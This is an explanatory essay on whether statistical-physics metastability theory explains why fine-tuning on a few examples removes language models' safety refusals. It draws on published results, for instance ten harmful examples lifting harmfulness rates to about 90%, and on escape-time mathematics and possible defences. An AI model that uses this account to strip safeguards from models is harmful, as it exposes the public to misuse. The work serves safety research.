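# Can metastability theory explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training?

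## Safety training, fine-tuning and metastable states

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Before releasing a model, most developers give it safety training, which is further training that makes it refuse requests for help with things such as fraud or malware. Anyone who can continue the training, a process called fine-tuning, can remove most of these refusals with very little data. Some people do this by accident while teaching the model something harmless.

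Physicists have long studied systems that behave a bit like this, such as water that stays liquid well below its freezing point and then turns to ice all at once. A state that lasts for a while but not permanently is called metastable, and metastability theory predicts how long a system will stay in one. It is unclear whether a safety-trained model is in a metastable state, but if it is, the theory should predict roughly how many training steps it takes for the refusals to fail and help identify changes that would make them last longer.

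### Training as a walk downhill

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights store what the model has learned, so a person with a copy of them can run the model and change it.

The loss measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. It falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text in those examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training uses gradient descent to move downhill on this landscape. It repeatedly calculates the slope at the current weights and moves them a short distance down it. The learning rate sets the length of the steps. A local minimum is a point from which every small step leads up, so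 a walk that only goes downhill ends there.

Measuring the slope on all the examples at every step would take too long, so the software estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The steps go downhill on average, but each has a random error, called mini-batch noise. Smaller batches make the estimates worse, and a higher learning rate makes the resulting error in each step larger. Huang and Deng (2026) therefore treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as a kind of temperature in their review of this line of work, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

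Developers run this procedure several times. Pretraining comes first. It uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and little tendency to refuse requests. In post-training, developers then train the base model on sample answers, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Safety training is part of this stage. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 answered far fewer harmful requests than the base version.

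Safety training and later fine-tuning update the model's weights in the same way as pretraining. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and takes more training steps on new examples, which define a new loss. The ordinary procedure has no mechanism for preserving what the model learned in earlier stages.

### Ten examples

That alone would lead us to expect fine-tuning to weaken safety training somewhat, but it is puzzling how little fine-tuning is needed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through the company's own service, and the other was Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 330 other harmful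 requests, covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama 2. Qi and colleagues estimate that the original safety training used thousands or millions of examples. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become willing to answer nearly anything, rather than just memorising ten bad answers. Ten times as much data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers by only three percentage points. This looks more like an abrupt change than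 a gradual one, though a rate near 90% has little room left to rise.

The examples don't have to be harmful. A different set of ten, none of which was flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool or the GPT-4 grader, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The increases with Alpaca are smaller than those with harmful data, but they came from the kind of training that fine-tuning services are meant for.

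Both models are now old, but the problem persists, at least for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well defences against tampering work in the real world as a gap in the evidence, and notes that retraining on harmful examples can still disable safeguards. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described open models as vulnerable to arbitrary tampering. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face in July that were labelled as lacking safeguards. Some of those labels refer to direct edits of the weights, so the total is not a count of fine-tuning runs.

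### A bottle of water below freezing

NWO-I's *Revolution in a beaker* (2011), a popular account from a Dutch research organisation, starts with a bottle of water that has been cooled below its freezing point but is still liquid the next morning. Knocking the bottle makes the water freeze.

Below 0 °C ice is more stable than liquid water, so the water would lower its energy by freezing. But freezing has to start with a tiny cluster of ice, and forming one raises the energy, because making its surface takes more energy than freezing its interior releases. The random motion of the molecules constantly produces such clusters, and nearly all of them melt. Eventually one happens to grow past the critical size, beyond which further growth lowers the energy, and ice spreads through the bottle. The energy barrier is the energy needed to form a cluster of the critical size, and the waiting time is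 how long it takes for a cluster to grow past that size.

How long that takes depends strongly on the height of the barrier. Foreign particles such as dust lower it, which is why ordinary water freezes not far below 0 °C. Without them, water may have to reach about −40 °C before it freezes, according to *Effect of diffusion kinetics on the ice nucleation temperature distribution*. A knock also helps, because its pressure waves briefly lower the barrier. Crossing the barrier is random, so two identical bottles will freeze at different times. *Accidental Origin of the Mpemba Effect in Freezing* attributes the old claim that hot water freezes before cold to chance, because the order in which samples freeze is partly random.

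Huang and Deng match concepts in statistical physics to concepts in deep learning, with loss corresponding to energy and mini-batch noise to temperature. The comparison can be extended to safety training as follows.

| | Supercooled water | Fine-tuning a safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Positions of the molecules | The weights |
| Height | Energy | Loss on the fine-tuning data |
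| Temporary resting state | Liquid | A local minimum where the model refuses |
| Lower state | Ice | Weights with a lower loss, where it answers |
| Barrier | Cost of the first stable ice cluster | Smallest rise in loss on any path out |
| Noise | Heat | Mini-batch noise |
| Waiting time | Time until the water freezes | Training steps until the refusals stop |

The analogy is loose in places. Molecules never stop moving, but a released model's weights change only when someone trains them, so the waiting time before escape includes only time spent fine-tuning. Temperature also works differently. Cooling water further makes it freeze sooner, because the barrier to freezing shrinks faster than the thermal motion does. In training, the landscape does not depend on the noise in that way, so more noise means an earlier escape. Huang and Deng also warn that mini-batch noise, unlike heat, is stronger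 in some directions and places than in others, which can make the textbook law for waiting times fail.

### What the theory would explain

If the metastability picture is right, it explains how ten examples could undo safety training that used far more data. The waiting time before a model loses its safety training depends on the height of the barrier relative to the noise, and not directly on the amount of safety training data. Even a million examples might leave a model behind a very low barrier. Because the waiting time rises so steeply with barrier height, a moderately higher barrier could make the difference between a model that fails after five steps and one that survives any fine-tuning run an attacker could afford.

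If safety training leaves a model in a metastable state, refusals should also hold steady for a while during fine-tuning and then collapse. Runs that differ only in the random choice of mini-batches should collapse at widely scattered times. Lower learning rates and larger batches should delay the collapse. A broader minimum should too, since Huang and Deng report that noise drives training out of a sharp minimum sooner than out of a broad one of the same depth.

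One of these predictions already has weak support. When Qi and colleagues varied the training settings for Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally left the models more harmful. But they trained for a single pass through the data, so smaller batches meant more steps. More steps, or the larger steps that come with a higher learning rate, would carry the model further from its starting point even if there were no barrier.

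### The rival account

The other, simpler explanation is that the new data push the model out of its safe state. Fine-tuning replaces the loss function, so weights that sit at a minimum when the examples reward refusal may sit on a slope when the examples reward compliance. In that case, training moves the weights downhill without needing a random fluctuation to dislodge them. Peng and colleagues describe fine-tuning in roughly these terms, as dragging a model out of a "safety basin", their name for the surrounding region of weights in which it still refuses.

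*The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition* (2011) reports computer simulations in which sufficiently cold water has no barrier left between liquid and crystal. Such water is unstable rather than metastable, so the methods for calculating the wait for a rare event no longer apply. Metastable and unstable water both end up as ice, so the ice can't be used to tell which kind it was. Similarly, observing that a model has stopped refusing isn't enough to tell whether its earlier state was metastable or unstable.

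A detail of the Llama 2 experiment favours the push. Each of the five steps used all ten training examples, so there was no mini-batch noise to carry the model over a barrier, yet half of the test requests still got the most harmful kind of answer. The speed of the change also favours the push. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps even on harmless data. Metastability theory can accommodate a wait of five steps only if the barrier is so low that it is barely a barrier.

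Researchers who favour a push disagree about its source. A common view is that it comes from a small subset of the fine-tuning examples, whose gradients conflict with the directions in weight space that matter for safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disputes this with an experiment on harmless data, in which subsets picked for the strongest gradients, for the weakest and at random all broke safety to a comparable degree. This is evidence against the need for a particular subset, but not against a push, since all the subsets may produce one.

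Another view, the "elasticity" account, puts the source in pretraining. As summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), it holds that each body of training data pulls on the model in proportion to its size. Because there is far more pretraining data than safety data, a disturbed model moves back towards its earlier behaviour. This explains the lopsidedness at least as well as a low barrier does, but it involves no barrier, since a stretched spring starts to return as soon as it is released.

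The two accounts can also be combined. Harmful examples might act like the dust or the knock, lowering a barrier without removing it. Noise would then still matter, and the waiting time would depend on the data. We therefore need to find out whether any barrier remains in the loss that the fine-tuning run is minimizing.

### Why it matters to anyone who releases weights

A company that keeps its model behind its own interface can inspect fine-tuning data, monitor how people use the model and withdraw it. It can do none of this with an open-weight model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that such a model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. Users can also switch off any external filter that comes with it, so the only remaining safeguard is whatever resistance the weights themselves have. The best open models trail the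 best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

If a barrier protects a model's refusals, developers could try to raise it, measure it before release, and state how much fine-tuning the model should withstand. If the new data simply push the model out of the state in which it refuses, there is no barrier to raise unless training can create one, and the effort is probably better spent on keeping harmful knowledge out of the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

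A developer can also assume that fine-tuning will remove a model's refusals and test how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes fine-tuning the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

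Whoever fine-tunes an open-weight model sets the temperature by choosing the learning rate and batch size. Even a real barrier would therefore protect safety training only if it held at the highest temperature that still leaves the model useful.

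## How long noise takes to carry training over a barrier

Chemists found the basic rule for such waiting times in the 1880s, when they were trying to explain why a little extra heat speeds up a reaction so much. Its modern form describes a particle that rolls downhill while random kicks push it about. In one dimension, the particle moves according to

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW

Here x is the particle's position, V(x) is the height of the landscape there, and V′(x) is the slope. In a short time dt, the slope moves the particle downhill by V′(x) dt. The term dW is a random kick drawn from a bell curve, and the temperature ε sets how strong the kicks are. At ε = 0 this is gradient descent with extremely short steps, and a particle at the bottom of a valley stays there. At any higher temperature, it jitters around the bottom until, by chance, enough kicks in the same direction carry it over the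 barrier.

### The exponent and the prefactor

The easiest path out of the valley is the one whose highest point is lowest. That point is the pass, and the barrier height ΔV is its height above the valley floor. Arrhenius' law then gives the average time that the particle needs to get across:

mean escape time ≈ C · exp(ΔV/ε)

The exponent depends only on the ratio of barrier height to temperature, so either halving the temperature or doubling the barrier doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor.

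Arrhenius' law leaves the prefactor C open. Eyring and Kramers supplied it in 1935 and 1940, as Berglund recounts in *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of the mathematics. In one dimension it is

C = 2π / √(V″(a) · |V″(b)|)

where a is the valley floor, b is the pass and V″ is the curvature. A particle in a sharply curved valley falls back to the floor quickly and soon makes another attempt, so a flatter valley holds it for longer. But curvature matters much less than height. Making the valley floor 100 times flatter lengthens the wait tenfold, and raising the barrier by just 2.3ε does the same.

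The standard example is the double well V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has two equally deep valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and a pass between them at x = 0. The valley floors are at height −0.25 and the pass is at height 0, so the barrier height is 0.25. The curvature is 2 at each floor and −1 at the pass, so the prefactor is 2π/√2, or about 4.44. The mean time to get from one valley to the other is then as follows.

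| Temperature ε | Exponent ΔV/ε | Exponential factor | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 12 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 148 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 10 | 22,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.0125 | 20 | 490 million | 2.2 billion |

The formula is exact only in the limit of low temperature, so the top row is a rough figure.

These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. Martin Day proved in 1983 that at low temperature the escape times follow an exponential distribution, as radioactive decay does. The particle's chance of escaping in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already waited. With a mean of 660, a tenth of the particles have left by time 70 and half by time 457, while one in twenty is still there at about 2,000. The standard deviation equals the mean, so if noise carries the model over a barrier, the spread of collapse times across repeated fine-tuning runs should be about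 as large as their average. The spread should be much smaller if a steady push causes the collapse.

With more than one dimension, the prefactor becomes

C = (2π/|λ₁|) · √(|det H(b)| / det H(a))

where H is the Hessian, λ₁ is the one negative curvature at the pass, and each determinant is the product of the curvatures in all directions. A broad pass now shortens the wait, since it offers more ways through. Mathematicians completed a proof of this formula only in 2004.

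The prefactor matters little in one dimension, but it may matter in a space with billions of directions. If the pass is 1% more sharply curved than the valley floor in each of 1,000 directions, the wait is about 145 times as long, which is nearly as large a factor as the whole barrier contributes in the double well at ε = 0.05. Neural networks also have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Huang and Deng describe the typical pattern as a few large curvatures and many near zero. The determinant at the valley floor is then close to zero, and the formula gives no usable number.

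### Noise that varies from place to place

So far the kicks have had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, which is not true of mini-batch noise. Around 1970, Freidlin and Wentzell developed a theory that does without this assumption. They asked how unlikely it is that the noise pushes the particle along a particular path. With uniform noise, the cost of a path is

I = ½ ∫ (velocity + slope)² dt

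and the probability that the particle follows the path closely is roughly exp(−I/2ε). Rolling downhill has a velocity exactly opposite to the slope, so it costs nothing, and any other movement costs something. The cost of the cheapest path from the valley floor to a given point, in whatever time it takes, is the quasipotential of that point. The mean escape time is roughly exp(Q/2ε), where Q is the lowest quasipotential on the edge of the valley.

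The proof shows why the wait is exponential by dividing time into equal windows. In each window the particle has the same small chance p of getting out, and if it doesn't get out, it falls back to the floor and starts again. Getting out therefore takes 1/p windows on average.

When the noise is uniform, the cheapest way out is the downhill path run in reverse. It costs exactly 2ΔV, which brings back Arrhenius' law. Where the noise is stronger, climbing is cheaper, because smaller and therefore likelier deviations are enough. In one dimension, the barrier height in Arrhenius' law gives way to an effective barrier:

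effective barrier = ∫ V′(x)/s(x) dx

The integral runs from the valley floor to the pass, and s(x) is the local variance of the noise relative to its baseline. Suppose the variance in the double well is twice the baseline on the upper half of the climb. The lower half still contributes 0.125, but the upper half contributes only 0.0625, so the effective barrier falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. At ε = 0.05, the exponential factor drops from 148 to 43, although the landscape has not changed.

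Freidlin and Wentzell's method gives the exponent but not the prefactor. It also works when the forces on the particle don't come from the slope of a landscape, though the calculation then no longer reduces to finding a barrier height.

### Counting in training steps

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the standard name for gradient descent on mini-batches. Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, worked out how it corresponds to the noisy particle. One step at learning rate η counts as an amount η of time. If the gradients of single examples scatter around their average with variance σ², and each batch contains B of the N training examples, the temperature in one dimension is

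ε = (η/2) · (1/B − 1/N) · σ²

For a large dataset, the temperature is close to ησ²/(2B), which gives the rule that it scales with learning rate divided by batch size. The temperature is zero when each batch contains all the data (B = N), as in the five-step runs that broke Llama 2's refusals.

Suppose the double well were a training loss, with a learning rate of 0.01 and gradient noise of variance 10 in each step. The temperature would be 0.05, so the mean escape time of 660 would be 66,000 steps. Halving the learning rate would halve both the temperature and the time each step covers. Escape would then take about 20 million steps, or 300 times as many.

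Without a barrier, the learning rate matters far less. A run that starts on a slope leading straight out of the region needs a fixed amount of time to leave, so halving the learning rate only doubles the number of steps. Hu and colleagues also treat a run that starts exactly on a pass and needs a little noise to move off it. The number of steps then grows as (1/η) · log(1/η), so halving the learning rate slightly more than doubles it. A small experiment could therefore distinguish activated escape from drift by fine-tuning the same model at two learning rates and comparing how many steps its refusals last.

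Hu and colleagues proved that their approximation holds over a fixed stretch of training time, but at low learning rates an escape takes exponentially long. The law also assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of weights is small. They give the example of a network with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.0001, for which the product is 100, and say that there is no mathematical theory for such cases. For a model with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, the product is 70,000.

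Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, closed the gap about long times by analysing the individual steps of SGD. They proved upper and lower bounds on the mean number of steps SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum. The bounds agree to leading order and give roughly exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate and E depends on the landscape and the noise. They tested this on a function of two variables with three valleys, running SGD 500 times at each learning rate. The logarithm of the mean time rose almost linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

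A long mean escape time does not guarantee that most runs take long. In their example, some runs went directly to the lowest valley, while others first fell into a side valley that was harder to leave. The time spent climbing out of that side valley made up most of the mean, even when runs started outside it.

Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, studied individual runs of gradient descent with added bell-curve noise of equal strength in every direction. They proved that, for any minimum from which the loss curves upwards in all directions, there is a high probability that the run either is outside a small neighbourhood of the minimum at some point within a short "recurrence time", or has entered the neighbourhood by then and stays until an "escape time" that can be exponentially long.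 They call this empirical metastability.

The recurrence time is (2/m) · log(8r/ρ), where m is a lower bound on the curvature, r is the starting distance and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. With m = 1, r = 1 and ρ = 0.01, that is about 13 units of time, however many weights the model has. If the run starts well inside the neighbourhood, the recurrence time is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the run stays there for a long time.

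We would want this kind of guarantee for a safety-trained model, but its conditions are strict. Leaving constants aside, the temperature has to be below ρ² divided by the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and ρ = 0.01, the limit is around 10⁻¹⁴. A longer guaranteed escape time also requires a smaller learning rate. And the theorem is about deliberately added noise, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use.

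### Barriers that depend on the ratio of losses

When a model fits every example perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, so the mini-batch noise vanishes. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derived that the variance of this noise is proportional to the loss near a minimum.

Putting that into the effective barrier changes the result completely. The integral of L′/L is the logarithm of L, so the barrier is no longer the difference between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum, but the logarithm of their ratio. The exponential of a logarithm is a power, and the escape time becomes

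mean escape time ∝ (loss at pass / loss at minimum)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of directions in which the curvature is clearly above zero.

If the power is 10, a climb from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by about 1,000, while a climb from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by only 2.6, although both barriers are 0.1 high. This could matter for harmful fine-tuning because a safety-trained model gives harmful answers a low probability. Its loss on harmful data therefore starts high, where a barrier would hold it for less time than one of the same height near zero loss. At a loss of exactly zero there is no noise, so the model never escapes.

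The dependence on n is also new. Each extra curved direction makes escape easier, and once n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), the formula gives no stable minimum.

Huang and Deng summarise this result as a power law in the learning rate, which is misleading because the learning rate is in the exponent. At a fixed ratio of losses, halving the learning rate still squares the main factor, just as in Arrhenius' law. The result differs from Arrhenius' law in how the height of the barrier enters the formula.

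Mori and colleagues derived the formula for mean-square loss, but language models train on cross-entropy loss. They report that the noise seems to be proportional to cross-entropy loss too. The derivation also assumes that the noise is weak and follows a bell curve, that there is a single most likely escape route, that the run moves only in the n curved directions, and that these directions stay the same throughout the valley.

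*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2020) models noise whose variance is a constant plus a term proportional to the squared distance from the minimum. The escape time is then a power of the barrier height instead of an exponential. The size of the difference depends on κ, which compares the curvature with its random variation between batches. At κ = 5, a barrier that would lengthen the escape time 148 times under uniform noise lengthens it about 25 times. As κ grows, the formula approaches Arrhenius' law.

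### Jumping instead of climbing

Noise that follows a bell curve hardly ever produces a jump ten times the usual size, but heavy-tailed noise does so quite often. Some researchers have found signs of heavy-tailed noise in the gradients of neural networks. The noise follows a bell curve when the tail index α is 2, and large jumps become more frequent as α decreases.

With such noise, a particle does not have to climb the barrier, because one big kick can throw it across. Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, start from a known result for continuous time in which the mean escape time is proportional to

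(width of valley / strength of noise)^α

To leading order, the height of the barrier does not affect how long the particle takes to escape. With α = 1.5, the particle takes 2.8 times as long to leave a valley that is twice as wide. Nguyen and colleagues showed that discrete steps behave similarly when the learning rate is small enough, but the learning rate must be smaller for models with more weights and for longer runs.

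If fine-tuning worked this way, developers would gain little by raising the barrier around a model's refusals. They would instead have to widen the region in which it refuses.

Researchers disagree about whether gradients have such heavy tails. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, argue that with light-tailed noise and small learning rates, escapes would take "an astronomically long time", which does not fit how readily SGD finds flat minima in practice. Meng and colleagues object to the infinite variance that the simplest heavy-tailed model requires, because training data are normally bounded, which keeps the variance finite. Huang and Deng treat the matter as open. For language models, they cite work that traces heavy-tailed gradients to the text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

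Most large training runs also use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size and so rules out very long jumps. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, worked out the consequences in one dimension. If no step can be longer than b and the nearest edge of the valley is a distance r away, the run needs at least r/b big jumps, rounded up. Calling that number J, the escape time grows as

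(1/η)^(J(α − 1) + 1)

In the double well, the edge is a distance of 1 from the floor. With jumps clipped at b = 0.4, escape takes three jumps, so for α = 1.5 the power is 2.5 instead of the 1.5 without clipping. At a learning rate of 0.001, that raises the escape time from around 30,000 steps to around 30 million. The big jumps also have to follow each other closely, or the slope pulls the run back to the floor.

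Wang and colleagues ran simulations on a curve with four valleys. With light-tailed noise, the runs never left the valley they started in. With heavy-tailed noise and no clipping, they moved among all four valleys. With heavy-tailed noise and clipping, they spent nearly all their time in the two wide ones. The theorem assumes that the whole step is clipped at a fixed length. Training software usually clips the gradient before multiplying it by the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate also shortens the longest possible step, and a run needs even more jumps to leave a valley.

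### Steps that are too long

Unlike the particle, which moves continuously, training moves in steps. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021) calculated the effect of this difference in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In a valley of curvature k, each step without noise at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. If ηk is below 1, the weights approach the minimum without overshooting. If ηk is between 1 and 2, they overshoot it at every step but still get closer. If ηk is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

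With noise, the variance of the weights around the floor is 2/(2 − ηk) times what the continuous theory predicts. This factor is 1.05 at ηk = 0.1, 2 at ηk = 1 and 20 at ηk = 1.9. A run that swings more widely reaches the pass sooner. In the escape formula of Liu and colleagues, the exponent is the sum of a part from the valley and a part from the area around the pass, and the valley's part is multiplied by 1 − ηk/2. If the exponent is 10 and half of it comes from the valley, then ηk = 1 reduces it to 7.5, which alone makes the wait 12 times shorter. The formula follows the trend in their simulations, although they had to fit a constant to match the absolute rates.

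When ηk exceeds 2, the run leaves the minimum even without noise, so this can happen in full-batch training too. At ηk = 2.5, the distance from the minimum grows by half at each step, so a displacement of 0.01 passes 1 within 12 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raises the threshold from 2 to at most 4.

The laws differ in how they respond to a lower learning rate, which an experimenter can easily change.

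| Situation | What mainly sets the escape time | Effect of halving the learning rate on the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, uniform noise | Difference in loss between pass and minimum | Squares the main factor |
| Barrier, noise proportional to loss | Ratio of loss at pass to loss at minimum | Squares the main factor |
| Barrier, long steps | Difference in loss, and learning rate times curvature | More than squares the main factor |
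| Heavy-tailed noise, α = 1.5 | Width of the valley | Multiplies it by 2.8 |
| The same with clipping, three jumps needed | Width divided by the longest step | Multiplies it by 5.7 |
| No barrier | Length and steepness of the slope | Doubles it |

This test can't easily distinguish heavy-tailed noise without clipping from drift, because 2.8 is close to 2. Measuring the scatter between runs would help, because heavy-tailed noise produces jumps at random times, while drift pushes steadily.

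### What a short fine-tuning run does to the assumptions

Nearly all of these laws assume that the noise is weak compared with the barrier, that the run starts at a true minimum of the loss it is minimising, and that the run lasts a long time. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps fits none of these assumptions well.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, 300 steps of plain SGD amount to 0.003 units of time. Weights need a time of about 1/k to settle in a valley of curvature k, so they would settle only in directions where the curvature is above roughly 330. In all other directions, the weights still depend on their starting point when the run ends. The theory of escape describes repeated attempts to leave from the valley floor, but this run may be too short to complete even one.

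An early collapse is also unlikely if the noise is weak. In the double well at a learning rate of 0.01, the prefactor alone is 444 steps. At a temperature of 0.05, the mean escape time is 66,000 steps, and the chance of escaping within the first 300 is about 0.5%. One run could collapse that early by chance, but if nearly every run does, the barrier is either missing or too low for the formula to apply.

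Small datasets also violate an assumption made by both Hu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues, that the noise pushes in every direction. Mini-batch noise comes from differences between examples, and N examples can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions. With 100 examples, the noise at any given point covers at most 99 directions out of billions. If the way to the pass lies outside them, these theorems do not guarantee that the model will ever get there.

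Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or a close relative. These optimisers divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Liu and colleagues estimated how widely weights scatter around a minimum under Adam without momentum. The variance is the same in every direction and grows with the square of the learning rate, whereas under plain SGD with a small learning rate it grows in proportion to the learning rate. The rule that temperature equals learning rate over batch size therefore does not carry over to Adam. Momentum also changes the temperature. Huang and Deng found that it multiplies the temperature of plain SGD by 1/(1 − m), so at the common setting of m = 0.9 the temperature is ten times what the simple rule gives.

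Adam probably weakens the other corrections too. If the noise shrinks as the loss falls, Adam divides by a smaller number and largely restores the noise, which weakens the case for a logarithmic barrier. If one gradient is enormous, Adam scales it down, so the long jumps of the heavy-tailed theory become rare. Freidlin and Wentzell's approach could in principle cover such an optimiser, but someone would have to calculate the most likely escape path with the running averages included, and the answer would not be a simple function of barrier height.

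The most doubtful assumption is that the weights start at a minimum, because fine-tuning replaces the loss that safety training minimised. Whether the weights still face a barrier depends on how much the new data change the slope of the loss around them.

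## What a new training objective does to the barrier

A safety-trained model usually sits on a slope of the loss that fine-tuning minimises, and with harmful data that slope is almost as steep as it can be. The cross-entropy loss for each fragment of text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next fragment in the example. The model calculates p from a score for every possible fragment, and raising that next fragment's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. Suppose a harmful answer in the fine-tuning data starts with "Sure". The rate is 0.01 for a model that already gives that word a probability of 99%, but 0.999 for a safety-trained model that gives it 0.1%, just below the maximum of 1. More thorough safety training therefore makes the first push on the score stronger, although the network's structure determines how easily a change in the weights can move that score.

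Fine-tuning can still face a barrier when the loss slopes at the starting weights. Berglund states the escape theorem for a region from which every noiseless path leads to the same minimum, and the run may start anywhere in that region. Weights that start away from the minimum first descend to it, and the wait to escape begins there. The theory fails if the noiseless path from the safety-trained weights leads straight to weights at which the model complies, because there is then no minimum along the way to escape from.

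### Tilting the double well

The double well shows how a push can turn one situation into the other. Let x = −1 be the safety-trained model and x = 1 a model that answers everything, and add a constant push f from the first towards the second:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − f·x

The push moves the left-hand floor and the pass towards each other and lowers the barrier between them. While f is small, the barrier falls by about f times the distance from floor to pass. The barrier vanishes when f exceeds the steepest slope on the climb, 2/(3√3), or about 0.385.

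| Push f | Left-hand floor | Pass | Barrier | Exponential factor at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 270,000 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 2,700 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 60 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | No barrier |

At f = 0.3 the barrier is barely higher than the temperature, so Arrhenius' law is no longer reliable.

A barrier's steepness matters more than its height in resisting the push from a new training objective. Spreading the same height over ten times the distance makes the slope a tenth as steep, so a tenth of the push would remove the barrier. A developer who raises the loss very gradually around a model's refusals may therefore build a high barrier that the first batch of harmful data removes.

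At f = 0.2, the particle starts at x = −1, slides to −0.88 without any noise and stops. The loss falls by only 0.011. The particle then needs noise to escape, and the Kramers formula gives a mean wait of about 350 units of time, compared with 1.2 million without the push. Because a run like this drifts first and escapes later, an early fall in the loss does not show whether drift or escape ends the refusals.

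Above the threshold the particle slides all the way across, but it can do so slowly. At f = 0.4 it takes 19 units of time to get from −1 to 1, and it spends 13 of them between −0.75 and −0.4, where the slope is nearly zero. At f = 1 the whole trip takes 2.2 units. Just above the threshold, a noiseless run can therefore linger for a long time and then collapse, even though there is no barrier. Metastability also predicts a plateau followed by a sudden collapse, so seeing that pattern is not good evidence for a barrier.

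### Three meanings of "barrier"

Papers on fine-tuning use "barrier" for several quantities, but only the energy barrier determines the waiting time before escape. This barrier is a property of the loss being trained. Finding its exact height would require comparing every possible path through billions of dimensions, so researchers measure quantities that are easier to obtain.

The interpolation barrier is the largest excess loss on the straight line between two models. Researchers usually measure the excess relative to a baseline that changes linearly from one model's loss to the other's. In the double well, the excess between x = −1 and x = 1 is (x² − 1)²/4, which peaks at 0.25. The push f doesn't change this peak, because it tilts the loss and the baseline by the same amount. At f = 0.5, the interpolation barrier is still 0.25, even though a particle can slide from x = −1 to the other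 side without any noise.

A positive interpolation barrier is therefore weak evidence that anything protects the model. An interpolation barrier of zero is more informative, because if the second model also has the lower loss, the loss along the straight line never rises above its starting value, so there is no energy barrier between the two models.

The edge of the safety basin is a change in behaviour, and the loss doesn't have to change sharply there. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* places the edge where the attack success rate passes a chosen threshold, and describes it as a step with little gradual decline.

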